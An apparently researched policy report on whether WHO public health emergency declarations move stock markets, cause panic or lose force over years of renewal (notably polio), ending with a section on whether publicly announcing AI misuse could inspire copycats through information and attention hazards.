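| COVID-19 | 6 January 2020 | +8.3% |

The H1N1 date can't be right for this purpose. Nobody had identified the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic in November 2008, so the notice presumably concerned some other swine flu infection. The 30 days after it ended in January 2009, more than three months before WHO declared an emergency. Health care companies did well then, but this was in the middle of the financial crisis, and in a crisis investors often move into businesses whose customers can't easily stop buying.

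The date is sensible for COVID-19, but health care shares were already beating the benchmark before the notice. They gained 17.9% relative to the benchmark over the 61 days around the notice, and more than half of that gain came on or before the day of the notice. Some investors may have acted on the first reports from Wuhan at the end of December, but those reports can't explain the 3.9% gain between 30 and 21 trading days before the notice, in November and early December.

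Alberti and colleagues' results also provide a small, unintended test of the January declaration. Trading days 11 to 20 after their event day run from about 21 January to early February, so they include the PHEIC declaration. Health care shares gained about 1% in those ten days, which was not statistically significant, after gaining 6.1% in the previous ten. If investors wanted to bet on vaccines and tests, they seem to have done so before the declaration.

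### What does a null result show?

A WHO declaration could matter to investors without having an effect that these studies would detect.

Investors may have expected the declaration and sold in advance. If so, the losses should appear in the days before it, and a decision not to declare an emergency should push prices back up. The WHO's first such decision on COVID-19 is a poor test of this because it came on 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan went into lockdown.

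The news may be too small to move the indices. Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone make up a tiny part of the world economy, and even a disastrous Ebola epidemic there would hardly change the value of the companies in a global index. This is probably the best explanation for how markets responded to the polio declaration and both Ebola declarations. It also fits SARS, when national indices mostly held up while hotel shares collapsed, and February 2020, when shares of American companies that depended on China fell behind while the market as a whole stayed fairly steady.

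The test may instead have **lacked power**, meaning that it would have missed a real effect. Suppose a national index has random abnormal movements of 0.8% a day. Over a 31-day window, it would have to lose almost 9% for the result to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a declaration that reduced a country's market value by 3%. Averaging 26 indices helps, but markets tend to move together, so it helps less than averaging 26 independent ones would, and the sample includes only six declarations.

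The null results rule out large, lasting effects of the five earlier declarations on most national markets relative to the rest of the world, but not a drop of 1% or 2%, or a bigger one in a few exposed companies. They are evidence against declarations regularly revealing alarming information, but they can't show that a declaration is an empty statement, because investors may have expected it.

The surprise mpox declaration of July 2022 should allow a better test. Tedros announced it on a Saturday, so stock markets could first respond on Monday 25 July. A researcher could compare companies that make smallpox and mpox vaccines with other biotechnology companies that day, which would avoid both the long window and the world benchmark. The Ebola declaration of May 2026 would be a weaker test, because investors also had other news about the outbreak that Monday.

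## Do declarations cause public panic?

Most people outside the affected countries have reacted to declarations about as mildly as stock markets have. Searches for "coronavirus" outside China began to fall the day after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency. The largest wave of panic buying came six weeks later, when governments were announcing lockdowns. Epidemics make people shun survivors and avoid clinics, but there is little evidence that declarations cause this. In eastern DRC in 2026, many people did not believe the warnings.

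### Attention, worry, protection and panic

People who look up the symptoms of mpox are paying attention but may not be worried. They can also worry without doing anything about it, or buy extra soap while staying calm. Calling a reaction panic is a stronger claim, because it means that fear has made people act wildly or against their own interests.

| Reaction | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
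| Attention | Internet searches | Curiosity and fear look the same |
| Worry | Surveys | Researchers rarely have one from just before the declaration |
| Protective behaviour | Purchases of masks, soap or thermometers | Sales stop when shops run out |
| Panic | Sudden stockpiling, or a sharp fall in clinic visits | Either can be a sensible response |

Most of the research relies on Google Trends, which is free and gives daily figures. Google calculates the daily share of a country's searches that include a given term, then sets the highest day in the chosen period to 100. A score of 50 means half the peak share. The scores don't show how many people searched, and a score of 100 in Britain may represent a larger or smaller share of searches than a score of 100 in America.

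### Searches rise briefly, if at all

*More effective strategies are required to strengthen public awareness of COVID-19* (Hu, Lou and colleagues, 2020) tracked searches for several names for the new virus in six English-speaking countries. These are the scores for two of them.

| Date in 2020 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 60 | 100 |
| 29 January | 52 | 86 |
| 30 January (PHEIC) | 84 | 84 |
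| 31 January | 100 | 92 |
| 1 February | 69 | 73 |
| 4 February | 47 | 63 |
| 12 February | 97 | 77 |

British searches nearly doubled in two days and were back below their starting level by 4 February. American searches peaked before the declaration and hardly changed after it. WHO's declaration may not have caused even the British jump, because the country confirmed its first two cases on 31 January. British searches climbed almost as high again after the disease received its official name on 11 February, although the new name was one of the search terms.

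*Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2020) found that searches for "coronavirus" outside China stayed low until late February, when the virus began to spread in Italy. By then China had almost 80,000 cases.

Mpox provides better evidence that a declaration can attract attention. In *Trends in Online Search Activity and the Correlation with Daily New Cases*, Du, Qin and colleagues (2023) fitted separate trend lines to searches before and after the declaration of 23 July 2022 and measured the jump between them. The paper reports a worldwide increase of about 43%, but its equation implies a jump of about 43 points on a 100-point scale, which would be much more than 43% if searches had been low. Searches then declined by about 0.8 points a day. At that rate, the jump would have disappeared in about 54 days.

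Searches jumped in 62 of 194 countries and territories, including 22 of the 43 in Europe but only four of the 49 in Africa, where mpox had circulated for decades. They peaked worldwide on 4 August, twelve days after WHO's declaration and the same day the United States declared its own emergency, so the US declaration may account for some of the 43 points. Du and colleagues say they adjusted for new cases, but their published equation has no term for cases. Searches had also peaked on 23 May, two months before any declaration.

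*Public Attention to Mpox in China During the Pandemic* identifies four months between 2022 and 2025 when mpox searches peaked. They include August 2024, when WHO declared its second mpox emergency, but not July 2022, when it declared the first.

Few people acted on the COVID-19 declaration, and if anything the public was too calm in February 2020. Hou and colleagues also tracked searches for masks and hand sanitiser, which are closer to behaviour. In Japan, South Korea and Singapore, these searches rose after China confirmed that the virus was passing between people, and peaked around the end of January. In Europe and the United States, they stayed low until 23 February, when Italy's case count rose from 11 to 123. People in India, Brazil and South Africa did not respond until March.

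### Panic buying in 54 countries

Keane and Neal (2020), in *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic*, built a daily index of panic buying for 54 countries from January to April 2020. They started with ten search terms, translated into 23 languages, and used factor analysis to find which ones rose and fell together. Searches for "toilet paper", "panic", "panic buying" and "hoarding" formed one group. Searches for pasta, rice and other foods rose more slowly and stayed high through April, probably because people were shopping online. The final index therefore combines those four terms with "supermarket".

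The index spiked in mid-March, which matches shop sales. In the week ending 15 March, spending on paper products was 50% higher than a year earlier in Italy, 134% higher in Britain and 217% higher in the United States.

Keane and Neal then estimated how the index responded to government announcements and to new cases, at home and abroad. They scored restrictions on movement within a country from 0 to 5. Closing schools, for example, added one point.

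| Announcement | Effect on the panic index |
|---|---|
| One more point of internal restrictions, 21 February | +19% the same day, peaking at +30% on day 2 |
| The same, 13 March | Peaking at +20% on day 2 |
| The same, 1 April | None detectable |
| Economic stimulus | Small and brief |
| Travel restrictions | None detectable |

The effects of restrictions multiply, so a government that went from no restrictions to the maximum in mid-March would have raised the index to about two and a half times its previous level. The effect of internal restrictions faded within a week to ten days. On a typical day in March, growth in world cases raised the index by about 23%, compared with 8% for growth in domestic cases.

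The model does not include WHO announcements, so it can't directly show whether they caused panic buying. The timing is weak evidence that the PHEIC declaration did not. The first panic buying was in Singapore and Taiwan from 6 to 10 February, a week after the declaration, and Singapore had its own trigger when it raised its national alert level on 7 February.

The word "pandemic" is harder to rule out as a cause of panic. In Europe and North America, the average index rose from a normal level of 0.40 to a peak of 2.80 on 11 March, the day Tedros used the word. Trump's announcement of the American travel ban can't explain that peak, because the index uses Universal Time, and in Universal Time he spoke on 12 March. But Italy's lockdown and the rapid growth in cases could explain the peak even if WHO's statement had no effect.

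Keane and Neal take no position on whether the buying was irrational. A household has good reason to stock up early if a lockdown will make shopping harder or if other people are about to empty the shelves. *Consumer Stockpiling under the Impact of a Global Disaster* (2021) surveyed people in 31 countries and identified two motives, fear and the expectation of a shortage. The shortages hurt elderly and disabled people most, whatever the buyers' motives.

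### The Zika alert, abortion requests and births

People made much more serious decisions over Zika. On 17 November 2015, eleven weeks before the PHEIC declaration, the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, issued an alert about the virus. Several governments then warned women about microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads, and some advised them to avoid pregnancy. Abortion was illegal or highly restricted in most of Latin America.

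*Requests for Abortion in Latin America Related to Concern about Zika Virus* (Aiken et al., 2016) examined requests to Women on Web, a nonprofit that provides abortion pills online. It used data from 19 countries going back to January 2010 to judge whether requests rose after the Zika alert. In the countries with significant increases, requests rose by between 36% (Costa Rica) and 108% (Brazil), according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Zika Virus Fueling Online Demand for Abortion Pills in Latin America*.

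Among the comparison countries, requests increased only slightly in Argentina and Peru and not significantly in a third group, which suggests that this was not a general rise in demand. Many women gave Zika as their reason, but Aiken cautioned in Princeton University's *Zika virus alerts may have prompted uptick in abortion requests* (2016) that the team could not definitely attribute the rise to it. *Analysing the intersection between health emergencies and abortion during Zika* found that 32% of the requests it examined named Zika as the only reason.

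The data end on 2 March 2016, so they cover fifteen weeks after the alert but only about four after the PHEIC. The study is good evidence that official warnings, together with news about affected babies, can change behaviour, but it provides little evidence of what WHO's declaration added.

Births also fell. *Fertility trends during successive novel infectious disease outbreaks* found that Brazil's fertility rate was steady from 2011 to 2015, dropped in 2016 and returned to its earlier level in 2017. No baby boom followed, so couples had apparently not just postponed those births. The 27% fall that *Zika virus outbreak* reports for the state of Pernambuco is less reliable, because the paper compares September 2015 with November 2016, and births in Brazil vary with the season.

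Fear may not fully explain why births fell during the Zika epidemic. In Rio de Janeiro, births between September and December 2016 were 15% lower than a year before, and the drop closely followed the number of Zika cases 40 weeks earlier. *Can Zika Account for the Missing Babies?* (Coelho, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the virus may have caused early miscarriages. But if fear led couples to avoid conceiving when cases were high, births would also have fallen about 40 weeks later, so the correlation fits both explanations.

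*Abortion after the Zika virus epidemic in Northeast Brazil* (Diniz, Medeiros and Madeiro, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 66% of women in the region said they had avoided pregnancy during the epidemic. Officials had told women to do this, so it would be odd to call it panic.

### Is mass panic a myth?

Sociologists who study disasters have argued since the 1950s that mass panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that ignores other people, and he found few cases of it. Lee Clarke made the same argument in 2002, after the evacuation of the World Trade Center, where people had mostly stayed orderly and helped strangers down the stairs. In later work with Caron Chess, he argued that officials are the greater concern, because they withhold warnings when they wrongly expect the public to panic.

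In March 2020, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he preferred to play COVID-19 down because he did not want to create a panic. In Wuhan, the health commission issued four notices between 31 December 2019 and 19 January 2020 that reported no clear evidence of spread between people. Searches for "coronavirus" on Baidu, China's main search engine, fell from 127,336 to 30,504 the day after the first notice and stayed low for almost three weeks. They passed 3 million on 25 January, five days after the authorities confirmed human-to-human transmission. The notices seem to have reduced public attention to the outbreak, whether or not Wuhan's officials feared a panic.

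Keane and Neal found that early restrictions caused more panic buying than late ones, but the panic buying ended within ten days, and they think acting early was probably still right.

Fear can still do a lot of damage without a stampede. People can hoard food, shun survivors or stay away from hospitals while remaining fairly calm. Much of the classic research is also about fires, earthquakes and similar disasters, in which neighbours face the same danger and can help each other, whereas in an epidemic people may fear that their neighbours will infect them. Quarantelli's findings therefore don't rule out stigma or avoided care, which his definition of panic leaves out.

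Stigma was part of the argument over the first mpox declaration. Most known cases in 2022 were among men who have sex with men, and committee members who opposed a PHEIC warned that it could increase discrimination, particularly where homosexuality is a crime. Tedros declared one anyway, and said stigma could be as dangerous as any virus. Later that year WHO replaced the name "monkeypox" with "mpox", partly because of racist language online. No survey appears to have compared stigma just before and just after the declaration, so neither side can show it was right.

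By mid-August, three months after the declaration, GeoPoll's *DRC Ebola Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices Survey* (2026) had 1,497 respondents across all 26 Congolese provinces. About 49% said people would be uneasy about greeting a recovered survivor, for example with a handshake. Again, there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

Avoiding care may be the most harmful of these reactions, because untreated patients infect their families. In North Kivu nearly everyone knew about Ebola by October, but 85% of respondents said mistrust of the response teams would keep them from seeking care, according to an International Rescue Committee survey. Mercy Corps, another aid organisation, found people treating themselves at home because they feared treatment centres and stigma. These people would probably have feared the centres even without a PHEIC, so the evidence is a stronger reason to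 take fear seriously than to delay a declaration.

### When people don't believe the alarm

Nine days after the 2026 declaration, the charity ActionAid published *1 in 3 people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real*. The evidence for that figure is weaker than the title suggests. In the survey, 64% of respondents believed that Ebola was real and had no spiritual or mystical cause, so the other 36% must include some who thought it was real but had a mystical cause. The survey covered three health zones, and ActionAid did not give the number of respondents.

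Disbelief on this scale can arise without a declaration, and it had in this region before. In September 2018, ten months before the PHEIC for eastern DRC, researchers interviewed 961 adults in Beni and Butembo, and a quarter of them thought Ebola wasn't real (Winsor, 2019, *1 in 4 people near Congo's Ebola outbreak believe virus isn't real*).

Africanews' *Rumors and mistrust persist over Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes rumours circulating in Bunia that a vaccine would infect people, that Ebola was entering homes through the sewers, and that Western aid groups had invented Ebola to get funding. A declaration could make the last rumour more convincing, because aid groups do ask for more money when WHO declares an emergency. A resident whose clinic has received none of that money may find the rumour reasonable.

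Mercy Corps later found that more people accepted that Ebola was real and deadly, but fear and mistrust still kept some at home. GeoPoll's national survey was more encouraging, with 74% of respondents willing to take a vaccine and 88% willing to accept a trained burial team. But the survey was in French, so it probably missed many of the villagers whom responders found hardest to persuade.

### Official alarm or news coverage?

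It is hard to separate the effect of a declaration from the effect of news coverage, because nearly everyone hears about declarations from the news. Still, people often react without an official alarm. Australia's panic index jumped from 1.3 to 7.9 between 2 and 4 March 2020, with no important announcement and no large rise in cases. Keane and Neal also found that panic in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States rose and fell together more than cases and policies could explain. These countries share a language and many news stories, so coverage is a likely reason. In 1973, a joke on an American television show about a toilet paper shortage led shoppers to empty the shelves.

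A prominent person can have a similar effect. On 19 March 2020, Trump praised two antimalarial drugs as treatments for COVID-19 without good evidence. Searches for them peaked the next day in all the countries that Hou and colleagues examined. Corrections can also reduce searches quickly. Chinese searches for a herbal remedy called Shuanghuanglian rose sharply on 31 January, when the state newspaper *People's Daily* reported that it could inhibit the virus, and fell on 2 February, when the newspaper clarified that it did not prevent infection.

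### Wording that reduces harm

The Chinese data suggest that specific instructions prompt people to act more than a general alarm does. Online purchases of masks and hand sanitiser rose sharply on 21 January 2020, the day the government first recommended them. Thermometer purchases didn't rise sharply until 25 January, when the government advised people to monitor their health. But disinfectant sales rose a day before the official advice, and confirmation of human-to-human spread on 20 January would have increased sales anyway.

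People also have to be able to follow the advice. SSHAP (2026), a network of social scientists who advise on humanitarian crises, warns that telling people to wash their hands where there is no clean water only frustrates them. Mercy Corps found too few handwashing points in the places it assessed, and no reliable supply of soap or water. Keane and Neal suggest that shops hold extra stock or limit purchases before a lockdown is announced, which would make it easier to believe a promise that supplies will last.

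Where people distrust those giving them information, a chance to ask questions may help more than better wording. In Bunia, the radio host Verite Johnson invites health officials to his station and lets listeners, including those who have resisted the response, question them directly.

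## Does an emergency declaration lose force when it lasts for years?

No study appears to show that donors or governments do less because an emergency declaration has lasted for years. Polio, which has been a PHEIC for more than twelve years, is the best test case, and its recent troubles have better explanations than the age of the declaration. But each renewal now brings almost no news, which may have made ending the emergency harder than renewing it.

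### Twelve years of renewals

Polio almost stopped crossing borders between January 2012 and April 2013. By the end of 2013, international spread accounted for 60% of cases, according to WHO (2014). In the first months of 2014, when polio normally spreads least, it spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. It also turned up in a sewage sample in Brazil, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. The Emergency Committee feared that eradication could fail, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the emergency on 5 May 2014.

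WHO's Director-General declared an emergency over polio before she declared one over Ebola in West Africa. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* contrasts the two decisions and suggests that politics and past investment in a disease programme influence which emergencies WHO declares. The polio emergency was likely from the start to last a long time, because it was meant to protect the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO and dates from 1988.

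Chan asked the committee to look again in three months. It has now met 46 times, most recently on 30 September 2026, and the emergency was still in force in November, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026).

| Year | Cases of wild polio |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026, to late October | 49 |

WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) gives the figures up to 2019, and Memish and Ahmed's *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (2026) gives those for the last two years. Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

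The emergency now also covers vaccine-derived polio, which the 2014 declaration did not cover. The oral vaccine contains weakened live virus, and where few children are immune, that virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. Vaccine-derived polio caused 463 cases in 2024, almost five times as many as wild polio. Largely because of this wider coverage, the number of countries and territories on WHO's lists of infected places rose from 10 in 2014 to 24 in October 2020 and 31 in October 2025, even though there was much less wild polio.

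The travel advice also became stricter. In 2014 WHO advised Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, which were exporting the virus, to make sure that residents, and visitors staying more than four weeks, had a dose of vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before going abroad, and to give them a certificate. It advised the other seven infected countries only to encourage vaccination. By October 2020, WHO was also advising countries in the strictest group to stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination. Five years later that group had nine members, including Israel and Algeria.

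The programme has been short of money for years. The committee warned in 2020 of a funding gap from 2021 onwards, and by October 2025 the programme was nearly 30% short. Donors have pledged $4.7 billion of the $6.9 billion the current strategy needs (Bukhari, 2026, *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*). In October 2026, WHO's regional director for Africa said that countries were limiting campaigns to the highest-risk areas and that nobody had funded additional vaccination rounds in the DRC (Ake, 2026, *World Polio Day*).

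### Keep it or end it?

The travel rules are the most concrete reason to keep the emergency, because they are temporary recommendations that depend on it. Some countries require travellers to show a vaccination certificate. But WHO can also issue *standing recommendations* for a long-running risk without an emergency, as it did for COVID-19 in 2023. The polio committee discussed this option in August that year but decided that ending the emergency was premature, because the virus could still spread abroad and because removal "may send the wrong message", as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN reported. Neither kind of recommendation binds states, so a switch would change little in law, but the worry about the message is harder to answer.

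Supporters also expect the label to attract political attention. *Achieving the end game*, a paper on polio in Pakistan, describes this and the travel rules as the declaration's two main purposes. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2023), PHEIC status also allows a faster response and emergency payments. There is some reason to doubt the claim about payments, because none of the main Ebola funds clearly paid out automatically when WHO declared an emergency.

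Ending an emergency too soon is also a risk. Polio cases rose from 22 in 2017 to 176 in 2019, so ending the emergency in 2017 would have come just before a resurgence. The rise is good evidence that polio can come back. But the emergency was in force the whole time, so the rise gives little reason to think that the declaration holds polio down.

The case for ending the polio emergency starts from the legal definition of a PHEIC as an extraordinary event, which is hard to apply to polio at the emergency's 46th review. Clare Wenham, a global health policy researcher at the London School of Economics, made a similar point about an emergency that had become familiar, which she said was no longer unusual or unexpected. She also noted that WHO ended the Zika emergency when it judged that the disease needed longer-term planning. By that standard, the polio emergency would have ended years ago, because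 polio has had a long-term plan since before the current version of the IHR existed.

The committee acknowledged concerns about the "lengthy duration" in 2020 but still called the situation extraordinary, because COVID-19 had interrupted vaccination and the virus was spreading further. That description was reasonable, but the same conditions would also have been reasonable grounds for a new declaration if WHO had ended the old one in a quieter year. Wenham argues that nobody has robust evidence of what a PHEIC does, so nobody can say what ending one would do.

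### Why a renewal carries no news

People learn from an announcement only if it could have gone the other way. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that polio is still a serious international risk. She expects the committee to renew the emergency with 98% probability if the risk is serious, and with 95% probability if it isn't, because the committee fears sending the wrong message. After a renewal, she should put the chance of a serious risk at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%, barely above the 50% she started with.

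If the committee ended the emergency, she should lower her estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05), or about 29%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the committee's fear is reasonable. After years of renewals that look automatic, only an announcement that the emergency is over would change anyone's mind, and it would make people less worried. A committee that wants to keep donors worried will therefore renew, and outsiders will learn to expect the next renewal too.

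This is one form of *signal decay*, the loss of an alert's power to change behaviour. It can happen even if nobody is bored or distrusts WHO. But it doesn't weaken every effect of a declaration. For example, a rule that border guards must check vaccination certificates works as well in its twelfth year as in its first.

WHO does not treat the renewals as urgent news either. It announced the result of the May 2026 meeting on 25 August, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

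### What false alarms do to belief

An alert can also lose force because earlier ones were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this should matter to someone who knows the record:

P(severe | alarm) = (hit rate × prior) / (hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

The prior is the chance, before any alarm, that an event is severe. The hit rate is the share of severe events that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-severe events that do. In an example with 1,000 outbreaks, the prior is 10% and the hit rate is 90%.

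| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms over the 100 severe outbreaks | 90 | 90 |
| Alarms over the 900 other outbreaks | 45 | 270 |
| All alarms | 135 | 360 |
| Chance that an alarm means a severe outbreak | 67% | 25% |

The experts catch severe outbreaks equally well in both columns, but an alarm should be much less worrying in the right-hand column. Most outbreaks aren't severe, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

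They could raise their threshold. If that cut the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10% and the hit rate from 90% to 70%, the chance that an alarm was right would rise from 25% to 44%, but they would miss 30 of every 100 severe outbreaks instead of 10.

It isn't clear where WHO would fall in this table. It has declared emergencies rarely, nine times in seventeen years, though the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many people had feared. False alarms are also harder to count for diseases than for storms, because an early response can stop an outbreak but not a tornado. If the response succeeds, the declaration may look like a false alarm afterwards.

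### Do people really stop listening?

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because there are many of them and each soon proves right or wrong. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression model of United States tornado casualties from 1986 onwards to compare areas with different shares of false alarms. A tornado was more likely to kill people where that share was above average, as Simmons explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, and they now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

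Casualties are a better measure than what people say they would do, but they don't show why people died. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as housing, and a regression can adjust only for differences the researchers measured.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, tested whether people notice false tornado alarms and become less likely to take shelter. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the record of warnings in their counties. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to the paper. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their estimates didn't correlate with the false alarms in their own county. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter.

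Oddly, people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely are more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter. The surveys relied on people's own accounts, which may overstate how often they protected themselves.

Bayes' rule assumes that people know the false-alarm rate. These residents didn't keep track of it, so it couldn't lower their belief. WHO's professional audiences, such as aid ministries and vaccine companies, probably remember past declarations better than the general public does, so false alarms would probably do more damage with them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

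In laboratory experiments, where researchers set the number of false alarms, volunteers tend to heed warnings less after false ones. But these volunteers risk only a few points or dollars by ignoring a warning, so the size of the effect may be different in a real emergency.

The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 are closer to the polio case. The national level never dropped below yellow, the middle of five levels, and the level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended. A passenger who saw "orange" on every trip learned nothing about that day's flight. The government eventually replaced the colours with alerts about specific threats. The example illustrates how an alert can stop giving people new information, but it doesn't prove fatigue, because it doesn't show that people had ever changed their behaviour much in response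 to the colours.

Repeated health emergencies have not clearly stopped people from reacting either. Searches for mpox jumped in July 2022 while the COVID-19 and polio emergencies were still in force, and donors made their large Ebola pledges of 2026 after eight earlier PHEICs. Both were new threats, though, so these cases are better evidence about repeated declarations than about a single declaration that lasts for years.

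### Has the polio label worn out?

People seem to have stopped treating polio as an emergency. In November 2018, four and a half years after the declaration, the committee's chair, Helen Rees, had to urge all countries and partners to regard polio eradication as an emergency, according to *Public health round-up*. Pakistan's plan for 2024–2025 aimed at "restoring an emergency posture", which implies that the country had lost it. The Gulf Times opinion piece *fight against polio coming to a close* suggests that the continuing PHEIC raises the question of whether world leaders are paying enough attention.

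None of this shows that the cause was how long the emergency label had been in place. A programme that has missed its targets since 2000 would probably have trouble maintaining urgency whatever it was called.

The committee linked polio's current funding gap to cuts across WHO, its partners and national governments. HIV programmes have also lost a great deal of American money, although HIV has never been a PHEIC. If the age of the declaration were to blame, polio should have lost more than comparable programmes without a declaration. A researcher could check this by tracking polio's share of all health aid since 2014, but no such comparison appears to exist.

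Compliance with the travel rules is harder to judge. WHO asks infected countries to report on it regularly, but there seems to be no public record of what share of travellers had the vaccine each year. Compliance may well have dropped in 2020 because of COVID-19 rather than fatigue. With many borders closed, the committee accepted that countries might be unable to apply its advice, according to WHO (2020).

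WHO advises every country on its lists of infected places to declare polio a national public health emergency at the level of head of state or government. Compliance would be easy to check by counting the declarations. In October 2025 the lists included Britain, Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain, where the virus had turned up without causing an epidemic. If most of these countries ignored the advice, it would more likely be because the advice suits a country like Afghanistan better than one like Germany than because it is old.

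Polio trends in the two endemic countries are the strongest reason to doubt that a declaration's age matters much. Wild polio cases in Pakistan fell from 31 in 2025 to seven in the first ten months of 2026, while cases in Afghanistan doubled from 21 to 42. Both countries are under the same declaration, so its age can't explain why their case counts moved in opposite directions. Access to children is a better explanation. Vaccinators in Afghanistan have not gone from house to house since October 2024 because of security concerns, so parents have to bring their children to a vaccination site. In parts of Pakistan, good campaigns have suppressed the virus.

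Families seem to be tired of the vaccination campaigns rather than of the emergency declaration. Memish and Ahmed, who visited both countries for the eradication programme's oversight board, report that repeated vaccination rounds frustrate parents who lack other basic services. A mother in Kandahar who has seen vaccinators many times but can't find a doctor has good reason to be annoyed, even if she has never heard of a PHEIC.

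### Stretching the label to cover budget cuts

A label can also lose meaning if WHO applies it to very different kinds of events. In March 2026, the legal scholar Matthew Herder and three colleagues argued in the medical journal *The BMJ* that WHO should declare the withdrawal of American health aid a PHEIC. They cited a UNAIDS estimate that there could be six million HIV-related deaths and nine million new infections by 2030 if the aid does not resume (Cullinan, 2026, *US Withdrawal of Global Health Funding is 'Public Health Emergency'*).

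Their legal argument has a basis in the IHR, which define an "event" to include any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, not only an outbreak. Cutting off treatment for thousands of people could qualify. Herder and his colleagues admit that the proposal is weakest on the requirement of a risk to other states through the international spread of disease. They expect numerous outbreaks as programmes close, but most had not happened when they wrote. They argue that risk matters most, and that the American decisions have greatly raised the risk of international outbreaks.

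Such a declaration would not necessarily be a false alarm, because if the death estimates are even roughly right, the harm would be greater than in most of the nine emergencies so far. But it would make the term "PHEIC" less clear. People who hear it now can infer that a virus is spreading or threatens to spread. If it also covered budget decisions, they would have to read further to learn whether the threat was an infection or a shortage of money.

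A funding emergency would also be difficult to end. An outbreak is over when the cases stop, but a funding emergency could last until the US restored its funding or other donors replaced it. WHO has no control over either, so it might end up with another emergency that it renews every three months.

The proposal's supporters hope that a PHEIC would bring in money and cooperation from other countries. The Ebola record suggests keeping those hopes modest, since donors mostly announced their largest sums at summits and then paid slowly. The United States is also the government least likely to follow WHO's recommendations, because it has withdrawn from the organisation, as BMJ Group's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy* notes.

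Herder and his colleagues also want a PHEIC to help countries issue compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. That could lower the price of HIV drugs, but governments can issue these licences without a WHO declaration. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 2001 that each country may decide for itself what counts as a national emergency for this purpose.

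## Would announcing AI misuse invite copycats?

Announcing a serious case of AI misuse would probably prompt some imitation, and more if the announcement explained the method or showed that the misuse had worked. Suppose an international body could issue an AI alert, a formal warning that an event involving AI needs an urgent, coordinated response. Unlike a virus in a health emergency, people who might want to misuse AI would hear that alert and could be encouraged by it. The best evidence comes from other fields. Hijackings, suicides and attacks on software have all risen after earlier cases became public, although the estimates vary widely and some studies can't rule out other causes.

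### What an announcement can pass on

People who hear about an attack can learn that it is possible, that it works, how to carry it out, whom to target, and how much fame it brings. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He also named several types of hazard, which cover most of what an AI alert could pass on.

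| What the audience learns | Closest term in Bostrom | Example in an AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Idea hazard | Criminals can use AI for a certain kind of fraud |
| Proof that it works | Idea hazard | A real group did this and made money |
| The method | Data hazard | A technical account of each step |
| The target | Attention hazard | One kind of organisation is badly defended |
| The promise of fame | None | The attack led the news for a week |

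An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public. An attacker has far too many options to examine them all, so a warning can narrow the search even if it only repeats what anyone could look up.

Suppose there are 50 ways to try to do some kind of harm, only three of them work, and an attacker has time to try five. If he picks at random, he has a 28% chance of trying at least one that works. If officials then reveal that they are worried about ten of the 50, including the three that work, and he picks his five from those ten, his chance rises to 92%, even though the officials have not explained how to do anything. The warning helps him this much only because he knew nothing to begin with, so an expert who already had the same list of ten would gain nothing from it.

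Silence also has risks. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common any of these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his categories aren't enough to decide whether to publish.

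### The al-Qaeda memo

The most quoted example of an attention hazard is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program*, the two men started a small weapons programme the next month.

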